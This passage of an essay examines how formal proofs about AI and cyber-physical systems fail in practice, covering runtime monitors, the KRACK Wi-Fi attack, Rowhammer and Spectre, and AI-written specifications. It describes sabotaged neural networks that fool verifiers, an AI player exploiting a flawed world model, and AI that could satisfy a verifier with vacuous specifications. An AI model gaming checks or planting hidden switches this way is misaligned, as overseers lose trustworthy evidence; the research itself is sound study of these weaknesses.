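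Mitsch and Platzer address this with a third monitor, which predicts the next half second assuming that the real system departs from the model by no more than a stated amount. If the grip might be as low as 4, the controller may hold its speed only when d is at least v²/8 + v/2, which is 60 metres at this speed. The car would then start braking 52 metres from the wall and stop within 50. The drawback is that it would also brake 10 metres sooner on every dry road. On ice with a grip of 1, the car would need 200 metres to stop and would still hit the wall. Mitsch and Platzer accept this, writing that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be infinitely far from the model.

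So the theorem still depends on assumptions about the world, though weaker ones than the original proof:

- The sensors are accurate within known limits. If the distance reading may be a metre too long, the controller needs an extra metre. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose state the sensors reveal only in part. But a monitor that relied on the indicator at Three Mile Island would have found the valve closed, just as the model expected.
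- Nothing too drastic happens between measurements.
- The fallback works. This is harder to secure than it sounds, because the proof that braking is safe is also about the model. Once the alarm has shown that the model is wrong, that proof no longer applies unless the error is within the stated amount.
- The safety property is the right one. A cyclist between the car and the wall would not trigger the alarm, because the model contains no cyclist.

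A monitor that checks a physical system against its model can raise an alarm when there is no danger. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, proves that a bouncing ball never rises above the height from which it was dropped. To keep the algebra short, his model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball loses speed, so it sets off the monitor at once, even though losing speed makes it less likely to rise too high. If the model allowed the ball to lose any amount of speed at each bounce, the proof would need little change and most of these alarms would stop.

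### Handing over to a backup

ModelPlex gets its fallback from the Simplex architecture, a design from the 1990s that Ammann's warehouse robot also follows. An unverified controller runs the system, and a switch hands control to a simple verified one while there is still time to keep the system safe.

Engineers first work out the states from which the simple controller can recover. For the car, these are the states in which d is at least v²/10. When a neural network is driving, the switch accepts its proposal only if the car will still be in one of these states half a second later, so nobody has to predict what the network will propose after that. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second with 52 metres left, and the network proposes to accelerate by 2 metres per second every second. Over the next half second the car would cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 metres per second, from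 which it would need another 44.1 metres to stop. The total is 54.35 metres, so the switch rejects the proposal and the simple controller brakes. If the network proposes to hold the speed instead, the total is 50 metres and the switch accepts the proposal.

In the version that Ammann describes, the check before each move looks at least two steps ahead. The simple controller still needs a proof that covers the whole period until the car is safe, but engineers do that proof only once, for a device that only brakes. An airliner's simple controller would need a much harder proof, because it would have to fly to an airport and land.

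Mitsch and Platzer point out that Simplex and related designs usually check the controller and assume the physical model is correct. On the wet road, the switch would classify the car as recoverable at 42 metres, although the car needed 50. So a Simplex design also needs a model monitor that raises the alarm early.

The monitor and the proof depend on each other here, although Hatfield-Dodds thought that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The monitor checks the proof's assumption that the grip is at least 5, and engineers learn from the proof that they should check for a loss of 2.5 metres per second. Even with a monitor, a company that expects alarms every week, some of them too late, shouldn't tell customers that the car is guaranteed not to crash.

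Engineers can also monitor a model that has no proof behind it. For the table-tennis robot, Ammann suggests comparing real data with the simulation and switching to a backup controller when they differ too much. But without a proof that connects the size of the difference to harm, engineers would have to guess how much is too much. In table tennis a bad guess loses a point, and people can judge the simulation by watching the robot play.

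### From the simulator to the track

Car makers can't safely test collisions with real pedestrians, so some compare their simulations with tests on a track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a Lincoln saloon that ran Apollo, an open-source self-driving system. They built a detailed copy of a Californian test site in a simulator and wrote a formal description of a scenario in which the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The study gives direct evidence, though not proof, of how well a formal model of a street predicts what happens on a real one.

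The researchers simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, and about 2 per cent were unsafe. They picked seven versions and ran them 23 times on the track with a pedestrian dummy.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Same result on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5 per cent) |
| Safe, but close to unsafe versions | 10 | 9 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 5 | 5 |

Across both kinds of safe version, 14 of 15 runs (93.3 per cent) were also safe on the track. In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy because Apollo had failed to detect it for at least a second.

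So the simulator was good at finding versions worth testing, but much less reliable at predicting any single run. In one version the car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation, but once came within 1.94 metres on the track. Another version gave distances from about 3 to 14 metres in five attempts. The sample is also small. Even if the five runs with a wide margin were independent, they would give 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 45 per cent of such runs are unsafe. More runs would have taken a lot of work, since eight people needed half a day just to set up the equipment.

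Fremont and colleagues also measured the largest gap between the car's real and simulated paths in each run, counting a delay of one second as an error of one metre. If engineers could prove that this gap was always small, they could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road by adding the gap to the safety distance. In the four runs with good position records, the average gap ranged from about 5 to 11. If a gap of 11 were all in position, the simulated car would have to stay more than 13 metres from the pedestrian to guarantee that the real one would stay 2.5 metres away. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car, probably in part because it did not properly model the slight slope of the road.

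Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, can turn such measurements into an upper limit on the gap without a theory of why the simulator is wrong. Suppose engineers have measured the gap in n runs, and the next run comes from the same mixture of conditions. Each of the n + 1 runs is then equally likely to have the largest gap, so the chance that the next gap exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1/(n + 1). With 19 runs, the probability that the next gap will be no larger than the largest measured so far is at least 95 per cent. With four runs, it is only guaranteed to be at least 80 per cent.

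Like any record of past operation, this limit holds only while the mixture of conditions stays the same. A software update that makes the car corner faster could change that mixture. Statisticians can correct for a known change, such as twice as many wet days, but only if some of the measured runs were wet. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a vehicle must therefore keep checking after its release whether the conditions assumed in its tests still hold. She adds that a model can learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without being able to predict what would happen if only visibility changed.

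### Networks that round their numbers

Computers round most numbers, so their results can differ from those of a model that uses exact arithmetic. Proof can close this gap fairly completely, because a published standard describes how the machine rounds. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so a computer that works out 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gets 0. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1.

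A typical tool for verifying neural networks that label images tries to prove that no image within a small distance of a given one receives a different label. Most of these tools prove this about a network that calculates with exact numbers, but the networks people run round their numbers.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that rounding error in a running network can make a proved claim about it false. Jia and Rinard darkened an image until a verifier only just accepted that its label was stable, then searched nearby for an image that the running network labelled differently. They tried 64 images with five ways of running the network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. They succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with one fast method for graphics processors, but in 8 of 64 with a plainer method on the same hardware. A second, more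 conservative verifier did not certify any of the darkened digits, so its margin covered the rounding error. Jia and Rinard could still make it certify a false claim by designing a network for the purpose.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that contain sums like the one above. The result depends on the number format or the order of addition, and it can switch the network to wrong answers. One network was right 98.11 per cent of the time when a graphics processor handled ten images at once, but only 0.11 per cent of the time when the same processor handled one image at a time. All ten verifier set-ups they tested missed two of the four kinds of hidden switch, although one of those two never activated in the eight environments they tried. Szász and colleagues stress that more exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, since the theorem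 would still be about the wrong network.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) used a formally verified verifier to look for false certificates on three ordinary networks. He found none among the test images at the usual distances. False certificates appeared only for changes of about a millionth or less, which are far too small to matter. He then sabotaged the networks. In the one that reads handwritten digits, he added a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect at the end. The two steps practically cancel in exact arithmetic, so the verifier's results stayed the same. When the network ran in rounded arithmetic, however, adding such a large number made the original values less precise. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. In the worst of the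 three networks, 7.9 per cent were false.

Murray's remedy has the same form as the one for the wet road. He proved a limit on how far rounding can move a network's outputs, and his certifier accepts an image only if its margin exceeds this limit as well. It rejected every certificate he had shown to be false and, on most of his networks, few others. Mitsch and Platzer treat rounding in their monitors similarly. To check that a water level is below a maximum, a monitor compares the level's highest possible value with the maximum's lowest possible value. Platzer also describes VeriPhy, a tool that translates the monitors into machine code with a chain of proofs.

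These limits are possible because the standard fixes how each operation rounds. Szász and colleagues add that verifiers must know the order of the operations, which in many systems changes from run to run. Even a perfect certificate covers only small changes to an image, so it would not have shown that Apollo would recognise the dummy as a pedestrian.

### What would settle it

No standard describes wet roads, so testing whether a model matches the physical system requires evidence from machines in use. A good trial would take one verified controller with a monitor, for example on a shuttle bus, and have its makers announce in advance how often they expect an alarm. After a year they would report the number of alarms, how often the backup then kept the bus safe, and how often the bus broke the safety rule without an alarm. Each violation without an alarm would mean that a sensor was wrong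 or that another of the theorem's assumptions had failed.

The number of alarms would also help estimate ε, the chance per step that the model is wrong. With a check every half second, one bus could complete the three million checks needed to put a limit of one in a million on ε in 17 days of continuous driving. A hundred buses could do it in about four hours, but the checks would cover only one afternoon's weather.

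The trial should therefore include conditions that the designers did not choose. Testers who had never seen the model could soak the track, fit worn tyres or load the bus unevenly, and record how many metres were left when each alarm came. If the alarms often came too late, as they did for the car on the wet road, the engineers could use those distances to work out how much sooner the bus has to brake.

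## Whether an adversary finds what the model leaves out

Wet roads can make a model wrong by accident, but an attacker looks for conditions in which it is wrong. Tegmark and Omohundro think this makes proof necessary, because malicious AIs will very likely find the vulnerabilities in any system without a proof of safety, however well it did in tests. Critics agree that a capable attacker will search hard, but they conclude that it will target whatever the model omits, so they take little comfort in a model that is accurate nearly all the time.

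The wrap-round fault in Lean's runtime supports both sides. It occurred only for the 24 largest of the 2⁶⁴ amounts of memory that a program could request. Random testing was nearly useless, as the advocates would expect, because a tester who tried a billion values a second would need about 24 years, on average, to hit one of them. But a model with unlimited whole numbers would have been wrong only for those 24 amounts, and an attacker would have used one of them. Claude found the fault within 19 hours, and anyone looking for faults tries the largest number early.

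Tegmark and Omohundro write that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that a missile launches only after someone enters the right code could have been correct that whole time, but it would not have stopped anyone who guessed eight zeros.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

When a phone joins a network protected by WPA2, long the usual security standard for Wi-Fi, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and three colleagues proved that this key stays secret even if an attacker tampers with or replays the messages. Other researchers proved that the encryption is secure as long as the sender never reuses a packet number with the same key. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) reports that nobody found an attack for over a decade, apart from guessing the password.

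Then Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, found this one.

1. The router sends the third message. The phone installs the key, sets its packet counter to zero and sends the fourth message.
2. The attacker, relaying messages between the two, blocks the fourth.
3. The phone has finished its part, so it starts sending encrypted data and numbers the packets from 1.
4. The router has received no answer, so it sends the third message again. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets its counter to zero.
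5. The phone numbers its next packets from 1 again.

WPA2 uses the key and the packet number to generate a string of bits, the keystream. It combines the keystream with the message by writing 0 where two bits agree and 1 where they differ. Suppose the keystream is 1010 and the phone sends the messages 0110 and 0011 with the same packet number. The attacker receives 1100 and 1001. Combining these cancels the keystream and gives 0101, the same result as combining the two messages directly. If the attacker can guess the first message, perhaps because it is a standard request, combining it with 0101 gives the second message, 0011.

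The 2005 theorem was still true, since the attacker never learned the key. The encryption proof was also still true, but its condition that packet numbers never repeat had failed. Nobody had checked that the Wi-Fi handshake met this condition, whereas Computational Logic had used the conclusion of each proof in its stack as the premise of the next.

In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green blamed the missed flaw partly on the difficulty of analysing the two pieces together and partly on the IEEE, the engineering body that publishes the standard. Researchers had to wait six months after publication to get the standard free, and it contained no formal description of the handshake's states. A reader who verifies software replied that joining the proofs would have been easy if the committee had demanded it. Checking programs against the standard would not have helped,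 because the standard provides for accepting the repeated message. Green notes that iOS and Windows rejected it.

None of the five people who wrote the 2005 proof seems to have responded publicly. Galois, an American verification company, defends them in *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*. Neither proof covered the behaviour where the attack occurs, which Galois says was intentional. It argues that a proof rules out one kind of problem in one area, so people know to search elsewhere. Galois also admits that researchers are tempted to write "we have proved this protocol secure" when they have proved much less. The defence is logically sound, but it took twelve years for anyone to search in the right place.

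The IEEE's official countermeasure was meant to stop a device from reinstalling a key. A year later, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, bypassed it for the group key, which protects broadcasts to every device on a network. They let the victim install a new group key, then used messages from a power-saving mode to make the victim reinstall the old one. They concluded that the standard needed formal modelling.

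*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) models the handshakes, the sleep mode, the encryption and the queue of outgoing messages. Its attacker is stronger than a real one, because anyone who sees two different messages encrypted with the same key and nonce learns the key. The proof tool finds the key reinstallation attacks in the unpatched protocol and proves that the keys stay secret once certain patches are added. The paper assumes that a device keeps track of only its latest group key, so the analysis does not cover every way a receiver might reinstall an old one.

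Vanhoef's *Fragment and Forge* (2021) describes a set of attacks on the way Wi-Fi splits large packets and combines small ones. Cremers and colleagues had modelled each message as a single unit.

### What seL4's proofs assume about hardware

seL4's developers have been unusually open about their assumptions. In *seL4*, an early report on the proof, they assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code were correct. On some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, so that assumption has gone. seL4's current list has seven entries.

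| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is right | An ordinary programming mistake |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | Memory that changes when nobody writes to it |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly, and they do not otherwise affect it | An out-of-date copy of some data |
| The start-up code is right | A wrong initial state |
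| The developers identified every condition for the kernel's own memory accesses to behave normally | A condition they missed, which the proof checker would not reveal |
| No other device overwrites the kernel's memory | A faulty driver for a network card |
| The hardware model includes every channel that could leak secrets (for the confidentiality proof only) | Information that leaks through timing |

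Rowhammer violates the second assumption. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells, and rapidly rereading one row can drain charge from adjacent rows until a bit flips. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, note that a typical formal model implicitly assumes that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it.

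Spectre, an attack disclosed in January 2018, exploits guesses that processors make to save time. Suppose a program reads the i-th entry of a list only if i is less than the list's length. The processor may guess that the test will succeed and fetch the entry early. If the guess was wrong, it discards the result, but the data it fetched stays in the cache, a small fast memory. An attacker can then work out what the processor fetched by timing later reads. Before 2018, Murray and van Oorschot write, someone could have used a model of the cache to prove that this code affects only the parts of the cache used by i, the result and the list. The proof would have been correct, but its conclusion would have been false for many real processors. Meltdown, disclosed at the same time, let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory on many Intel processors.

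Rowhammer violated an assumption on the published list, but hardly anyone would have foreseen the attack from reading it. The assumption that "the hardware works as the model predicts" is general and too strong, like the one about wheels at Warsaw. To see how it could fail, a reader would have had to think of repeatedly accessing a row of memory.

A smaller omission had come to light years earlier. In 2012, after three and a half person-years of work, a team including Murray finished a proof that seL4 prevents unwanted flows of information between partitions. They warned that the proof might miss a channel in some part of the processor that the kernel never reads. Within a month Anna Lyons found one. ARM processors keep a mark that helps programs share data safely. The hardware model did not include this mark because the kernel never used it, but the kernel also did not clear it when switching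 between partitions. A program in one partition could conceivably have signalled to a program in another by setting the mark or leaving it alone.

The team then tried to prove, from a much fuller model of the ARM instruction set, that no other such state remained. In this case proof helped people look for omissions, but only among the things the fuller model included.

The seL4 developers responded to Meltdown by adding an option that keeps most of the kernel's memory out of reach while ordinary programs run. Timing leaks needed more work. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) describes time protection, a set of mechanisms meant to stop programs from learning about one another through the timing of hardware events. Verifying it includes proving that the kernel's C code touches only memory addresses in the permitted partition, which Liang was still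 working on in November 2025. The result will also depend on whether the processor lets the kernel clear or divide up everything that programs share.

A change that makes a proof possible can create new problems. Murray and van Oorschot report that the scheduler the seL4 team added for the 2012 proof might introduce timing channels. The theorem also requires users to switch off device interrupts, which many need. Murray and van Oorschot warn of a moral hazard, since assuming a weaker attacker makes a proof easier.

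But they also quote Gerwin Klein's case for the proof, which is that it takes 7,500 lines of C out of consideration, so people can spend their effort on what is left. Attackers can also read the list of what is left, but it gives them fewer places to try. The hackers in DARPA's HACMS tests failed to break out of seL4's partitions, though the rules required them to treat the hardware as correct.

### The dispute over provable security

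Cryptographers had been arguing about this for years. A typical security proof in cryptography is a reduction. It shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people believe to be hard, such as factoring a huge number. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007), Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the theorem-proof style is often of limited relevance to cryptography and can mislead. They gave the example of a widely used encryption method whose 1994 security proof had a gap that nobody noticed for seven years. They also objected to reductions that guarantee much less security than the difficulty of the underlying problem suggests. If solving the problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps and the reduction loses a factor of 2⁴⁰, the theorem guarantees only that breaking the scheme takes 2⁸⁸ steps, but users may choose their keys as if it guaranteed 2¹²⁸.

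A security proof excludes only the attacks covered by its definition of security. A 2002 proof about SSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, treated the receiver as decrypting each message whole. Real receivers decrypt the beginning to learn the length and then wait for that many bytes. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson sent a receiver data one byte at a time and counted how many bytes it accepted before reporting an error. The count revealed 32 bits of the original message with a probability of about one in 260,000.

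The theorist Oded Goldreich answered Koblitz and Menezes in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), writing that it felt ridiculous to have to reply. Paterson and Watson, who had helped break SSH, gave a more useful reply in 2010. They extended the model to include receivers that decrypt a little at a time, and proved a different mode of SSH secure in it. In *Provable Security in the Real World* (2011), they and Jean Paul Degabriele argued that researchers should keep extending their models in response to such attacks. Koblitz and Menezes are right that "provably secure" is too strong a claim. But SSH would have had the same flaw without the 2002 proof, and its designers would have known less about what remained to check.

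### Search without an attacker

Optimisers, programs that search for whatever scores best, also find errors in models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects examples. In one, Robert Feldt used simulated evolution to design a controller that would bring landing aircraft to a halt gently. The highest-scoring controllers applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. That force would have destroyed a real aircraft. The optimiser found the same fault as in the valve example, though nobody wanted it to.

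David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured the effect in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player must dodge fireballs, then trained an AI player entirely inside the imitation. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They could make the imitation harder to predict by increasing its randomness.

| Randomness of the imitation | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
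|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.5 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

In early trials, the AI found a way of moving that kept the imitation's monsters from firing at all. At the lowest randomness setting in the table, the monsters failed to fire whatever the AI did, so it had nothing to dodge. In the real game it did slightly worse than a player that moved at random, which scored 210. Ha and Schmidhuber had built the imitation from recordings of random play, so its accuracy on that play did not show how accurate it would be once an AI was optimising against it. Adding randomness made the imitation's errors harder to exploit, but beyond a certain point the player did worse in the real game too. The randomness worked somewhat like the margin in a cautious model, but without a guarantee.

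### A mathematical assumption that was false

Some proofs also depend on unproved mathematical statements. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on since about 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form can be true. Checking all the possibilities for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the hypothesis was that every method needs time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported the refutation by OpenAI's AI in October in "The Exponential Time Refutation", a post on their blog, *Computational Complexity*. According to Aaronson (2026), the new method's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), more slowly than any exponential function of n.

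Theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" remain valid, but they no longer give any reason to think the problem is hard. The refutation also rules out a stronger version of the hypothesis, which computer scientists had used to argue that finding the smallest number of edits between two texts of length n takes about n² steps. There may be other reasons to believe this.

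The claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has not made any computer faster at 3-SAT. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The hypothesis was about what happens as n grows without limit, so even if true, it could not show that a formula with 1,000 variables was hard. Anyone who relies on a hardness assumption for security needs evidence about problems of the size in use, and that evidence is mostly a record of failed attempts to solve them.

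### Who gains from faster searching

AI is probably making such records less reassuring, because a much faster search may solve a problem that people failed to crack for 20 years. The Wi-Fi flaw remained for more than a decade, but in 2026 an AI agent found the runtime fault in less than a day, and Trail of Bits found one of Lean's soundness flaws while testing code review with an AI model. These are only published successes, so they show that the search is getting faster but not by how much.

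In both of those cases the people running the AI were trying to help the developers. An attacker could run the same search, and who benefits depends largely on how soon the defenders can fix the flaws they find. Software developers can search a program before releasing it and correct later flaws within days. Chips are much harder to change. In 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw in AMD processors that went back to 2006, and nobody can replace all the affected processors quickly. Wi-Fi routers can receive updates, but many owners never install them. Faster searching should therefore favour the defenders of well-maintained software and the attackers of hardware and old devices.

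### What would settle it

The advocates' case would be much stronger if attacks outside the model became scarcer each time researchers widened the threat model, the list of things an attacker can do, and the critics' case would be stronger if such attacks kept appearing at the same rate. The Wi-Fi history mildly supports the critics. Cremers and colleagues ruled out a large class of attacks in 2020, and Vanhoef published a different class the next year in *Fragment and Forge*. But Vanhoef is very skilled and had been studying Wi-Fi for years, and one such sequence cannot show a trend.

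Researchers could take one system with several successive proofs, such as WPA2 or seL4, and give the same AI agent the same number of hours to attack each version. For each successful attack, they would record whether it broke a listed assumption, used something missing from the model, or worked against the verified part itself. This would be a better test than counting published attacks by year, which would mislead because the amount of searching also changes.

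The trial would need a fair number of attacks. If the agent found only ten and the two versions were equally vulnerable, eight or more would still be against the older version by chance about 5 per cent of the time. The agent should also be free to hammer the memory, time the caches and interfere with the radio, since forbidding these would restore the old threat model.

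## Whether cheap proofs narrow the gap

In 2024 Dickson and his critics agreed that AI would get better at proving things, but disagreed about whether it would help with anything else. Dickson thought most of the difficulty comes earlier, in writing the model and the specification. Experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and proof tools, so he doubted that AI at the level of a human expert would change much, and he thought AI far beyond that level would come too late. Omohundro expected provers as good as a mathematician with a PhD by 2026, followed by many safety applications. Ammann expected AI to help people write models as well as proofs. But Tegmark and Omohundro had admitted that turning everything an AI has learned into readable code might take an AI about as capable as a person.

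### What a faster prover can and can't do

CompCert's proof took about six person-years. By 2025, general-purpose AI models could complete small verification tasks unaided. On a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, cited in ARIA's cybersecurity call for proposals, such models wrote verified code for 82 per cent of tasks in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote and verified security software that runs without an operating system, including TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure web pages.

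On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) after several independent checks, a sensible precaution so soon after the faults in Lean. Michael Rubinstein's "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026) confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted that nobody would simplify a long verification, but this one was simplified within five days. However, few people care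 as much about the verification of a payroll program.

To believe the result, a reader needs to check only its statement, not the 17 million lines. The statement, which is short, is that every zero of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly one half. If the Lean version defines that function as mathematicians do, the hypothesis is true, and nothing in the physical world could make it false.

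The theorem about the valve is just as true, but it has the form "if the reading is within 0.5 bar of the pressure, the pipe is safe". A mathematician can reject any proof that uses more than Lean's standard axioms, but an engineer also has to assume, without proof, that the sensor is that accurate. A faster prover doesn't make the sensor more accurate.

Making proofs easier to produce still helps with parts of the gap. Of the 39 faults counted earlier in verified projects, 26 were in code that nobody had proved anything about, and an AI may be able to verify much of that code. Engineers can also repeat a proof under different assumptions. If the limit is 12 bar and the pipe can stand 13, the valve's proof succeeds for a sensor error of 0.5 or 0.9 bar and fails for 1.5. The engineer learns that the sensor must be accurate to about 1 bar, and can use the time saved to test whether it is.

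### Specifications that almost any program meets

If AI writes the specification as well as the proof, somebody has to check the specification. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls this the central bottleneck, because only the user knows what the user wanted. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. An AI can write a specification for either and prove that its program meets it.

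Lahiri's best example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". One can test the specification by changing a known right answer and checking whether it excludes the changed version. For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the right answer is [2, 3].

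| Result | Meets GPT-4's specification | Meets the corrected one |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 (right) | yes | yes |
| 2, 5 | no | no |
| 2 | **yes** | no |
| empty list | **yes** | no |

The corrected specification requires that an element be in the result if and only if it is in both lists. Without this condition, a program that always returned the empty list would pass. Such automated checks also found three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that human reviewers had missed.

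*Spec-Harness* (2026) reports a much larger test, of 14,934 AI-written specifications for Java code that a verifier had accepted. Of these, 25.7 per cent required nothing of the program. Only 65.2 per cent had postconditions that passed at least three-quarters of the correctness checks, and many of those also allowed wrong outputs. One method, Houdini, had the highest acceptance rates, 94 per cent on one benchmark and 67 per cent on the other, but only 2 per cent and 0 per cent were adequate. Among its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, 90.7 per cent had a precondition that excluded every valid input, so the proofs applied to none of those inputs.

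In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple pointed out that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. This is true if someone other than the AI chooses the theorem. If developers reward an AI for satisfying the verifier and also let it write the specification, it can succeed with specifications like Houdini's.

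An AI reviewer catches only some wrong specifications. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tested specifications for problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, on inputs that contestants had used to break one another's programs. The tests showed that 191 specifications by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were wrong. When the same model judged them, it accepted 49, about a quarter.

Some errors are easy to miss because the rest of the specification looks sensible. In one case from *VerusEval* (2026), the AI required a returned list to have the minimum length but forgot to require that it come from the given collection, so an invented list of the right length would satisfy the specification. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it allows every correct result, whereas in *VerusEval* a sound specification is one that excludes every wrong result. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their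 Requirements?* (2026) adds a category for specifications with errors that come from the program itself. An AI that reads a faulty program before writing its specification may turn the fault into a requirement.

These rates come from different languages, tasks and models, and newer models will probably do better, as GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. But most of the tasks were small, and contest problems come with clearer instructions than most industrial software. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) argues against reporting a single percentage of "verified" programs, because that figure combines three properties that don't always occur together. It also warns that its own simple structural check can reject a meaningful postcondition and accept an empty one.

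Better provers should expose some of these mistakes. When an attempted proof fails, either the specification is wrong or the prover is too weak. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) found that even the best model it tried, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on only about 30 per cent of carefully reviewed human specifications. Suppose 50 of 100 specifications are wrong, in the sense that correct code doesn't meet them. A prover that succeeds on 30 per cent of the right ones fails 85 times, and the specification is wrong in 59 per cent of those failures. A prover that succeeds on 90 per cent of the right ones fails 55 times, and the specification is wrong in 91 per cent of them.

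This catches specifications that demand something wrong, but not those that demand too little, which are the easiest to prove. For those, *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) describes a check in which researchers plant errors in a correct program and count a specification as complete only if the verifier rejects every faulty version. The check needs many more runs of the verifier, so it is more practical when proofs take little effort.

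People can also help specify what a program should do without reading formulas. The tool TiCoder looks for inputs on which an AI's candidate programs disagree and asks the user which output is right. For example, it might ask whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 have 2, 2 in common or only 2. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent with TiCoder.

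All of this evidence concerns what programs should do. None of these studies tested whether an AI can write true assumptions about a heater, a patient or a power grid.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme came closest to testing that. In its 2024 thesis, Dalrymple proposed that AI should help experts model systems such as power grids, find proofs about what a controller could do in those systems, and train a controller that people could verify. He divided the programme, now worth £59 million, into three strands, each meant to refute a claim that sceptics make.

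| The sceptics' claim | Strand meant to refute it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can formally specify what it means to be safe in the real world | Tools for writing models and checking proofs | Continues with more money |
| An AI that provably met such a specification would not be competitive | Machine learning, £18 million | ARIA cancelled it in November 2025 |
| Nobody would use such an AI | Applications, such as energy and supply chains | ARIA funded a first phase, then moved new money to cybersecurity |

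The £18 million went to the tools, and was more than the £14.2 million that an earlier ARIA call had offered for the software platform and its interfaces. ARIA also funds 22 theory projects to define languages in which people, and later AI, can write world models that soundly over-approximate many subjects.

ARIA gave three reasons for the changes. The best known is that general AI models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the capabilities the machine-learning strand was meant to develop.

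Dalrymple had also hoped to convince governments that AI with guarantees could make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and meanwhile deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. He argued that it would then be rational for them to agree to use powerful AI only with such guarantees. By May 2026 Nora Ammann had succeeded him as programme director. In ARIA's revised thesis, she judged a timely consensus less likely and shifted the focus to making society more resilient.

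The third reason concerned the applications. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to release powerful AI than through a general chatbot, because it hypothesized that companies might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. ARIA says rapid progress has proved that hypothesis wrong.

The first phase of applications has nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). They will finish their projects, but ARIA dropped the planned second call for physical applications. One team, SAILS, interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA says the team is now working with companies to build and test products, but ARIA seems not to have published any comparison of the models with real deliveries.

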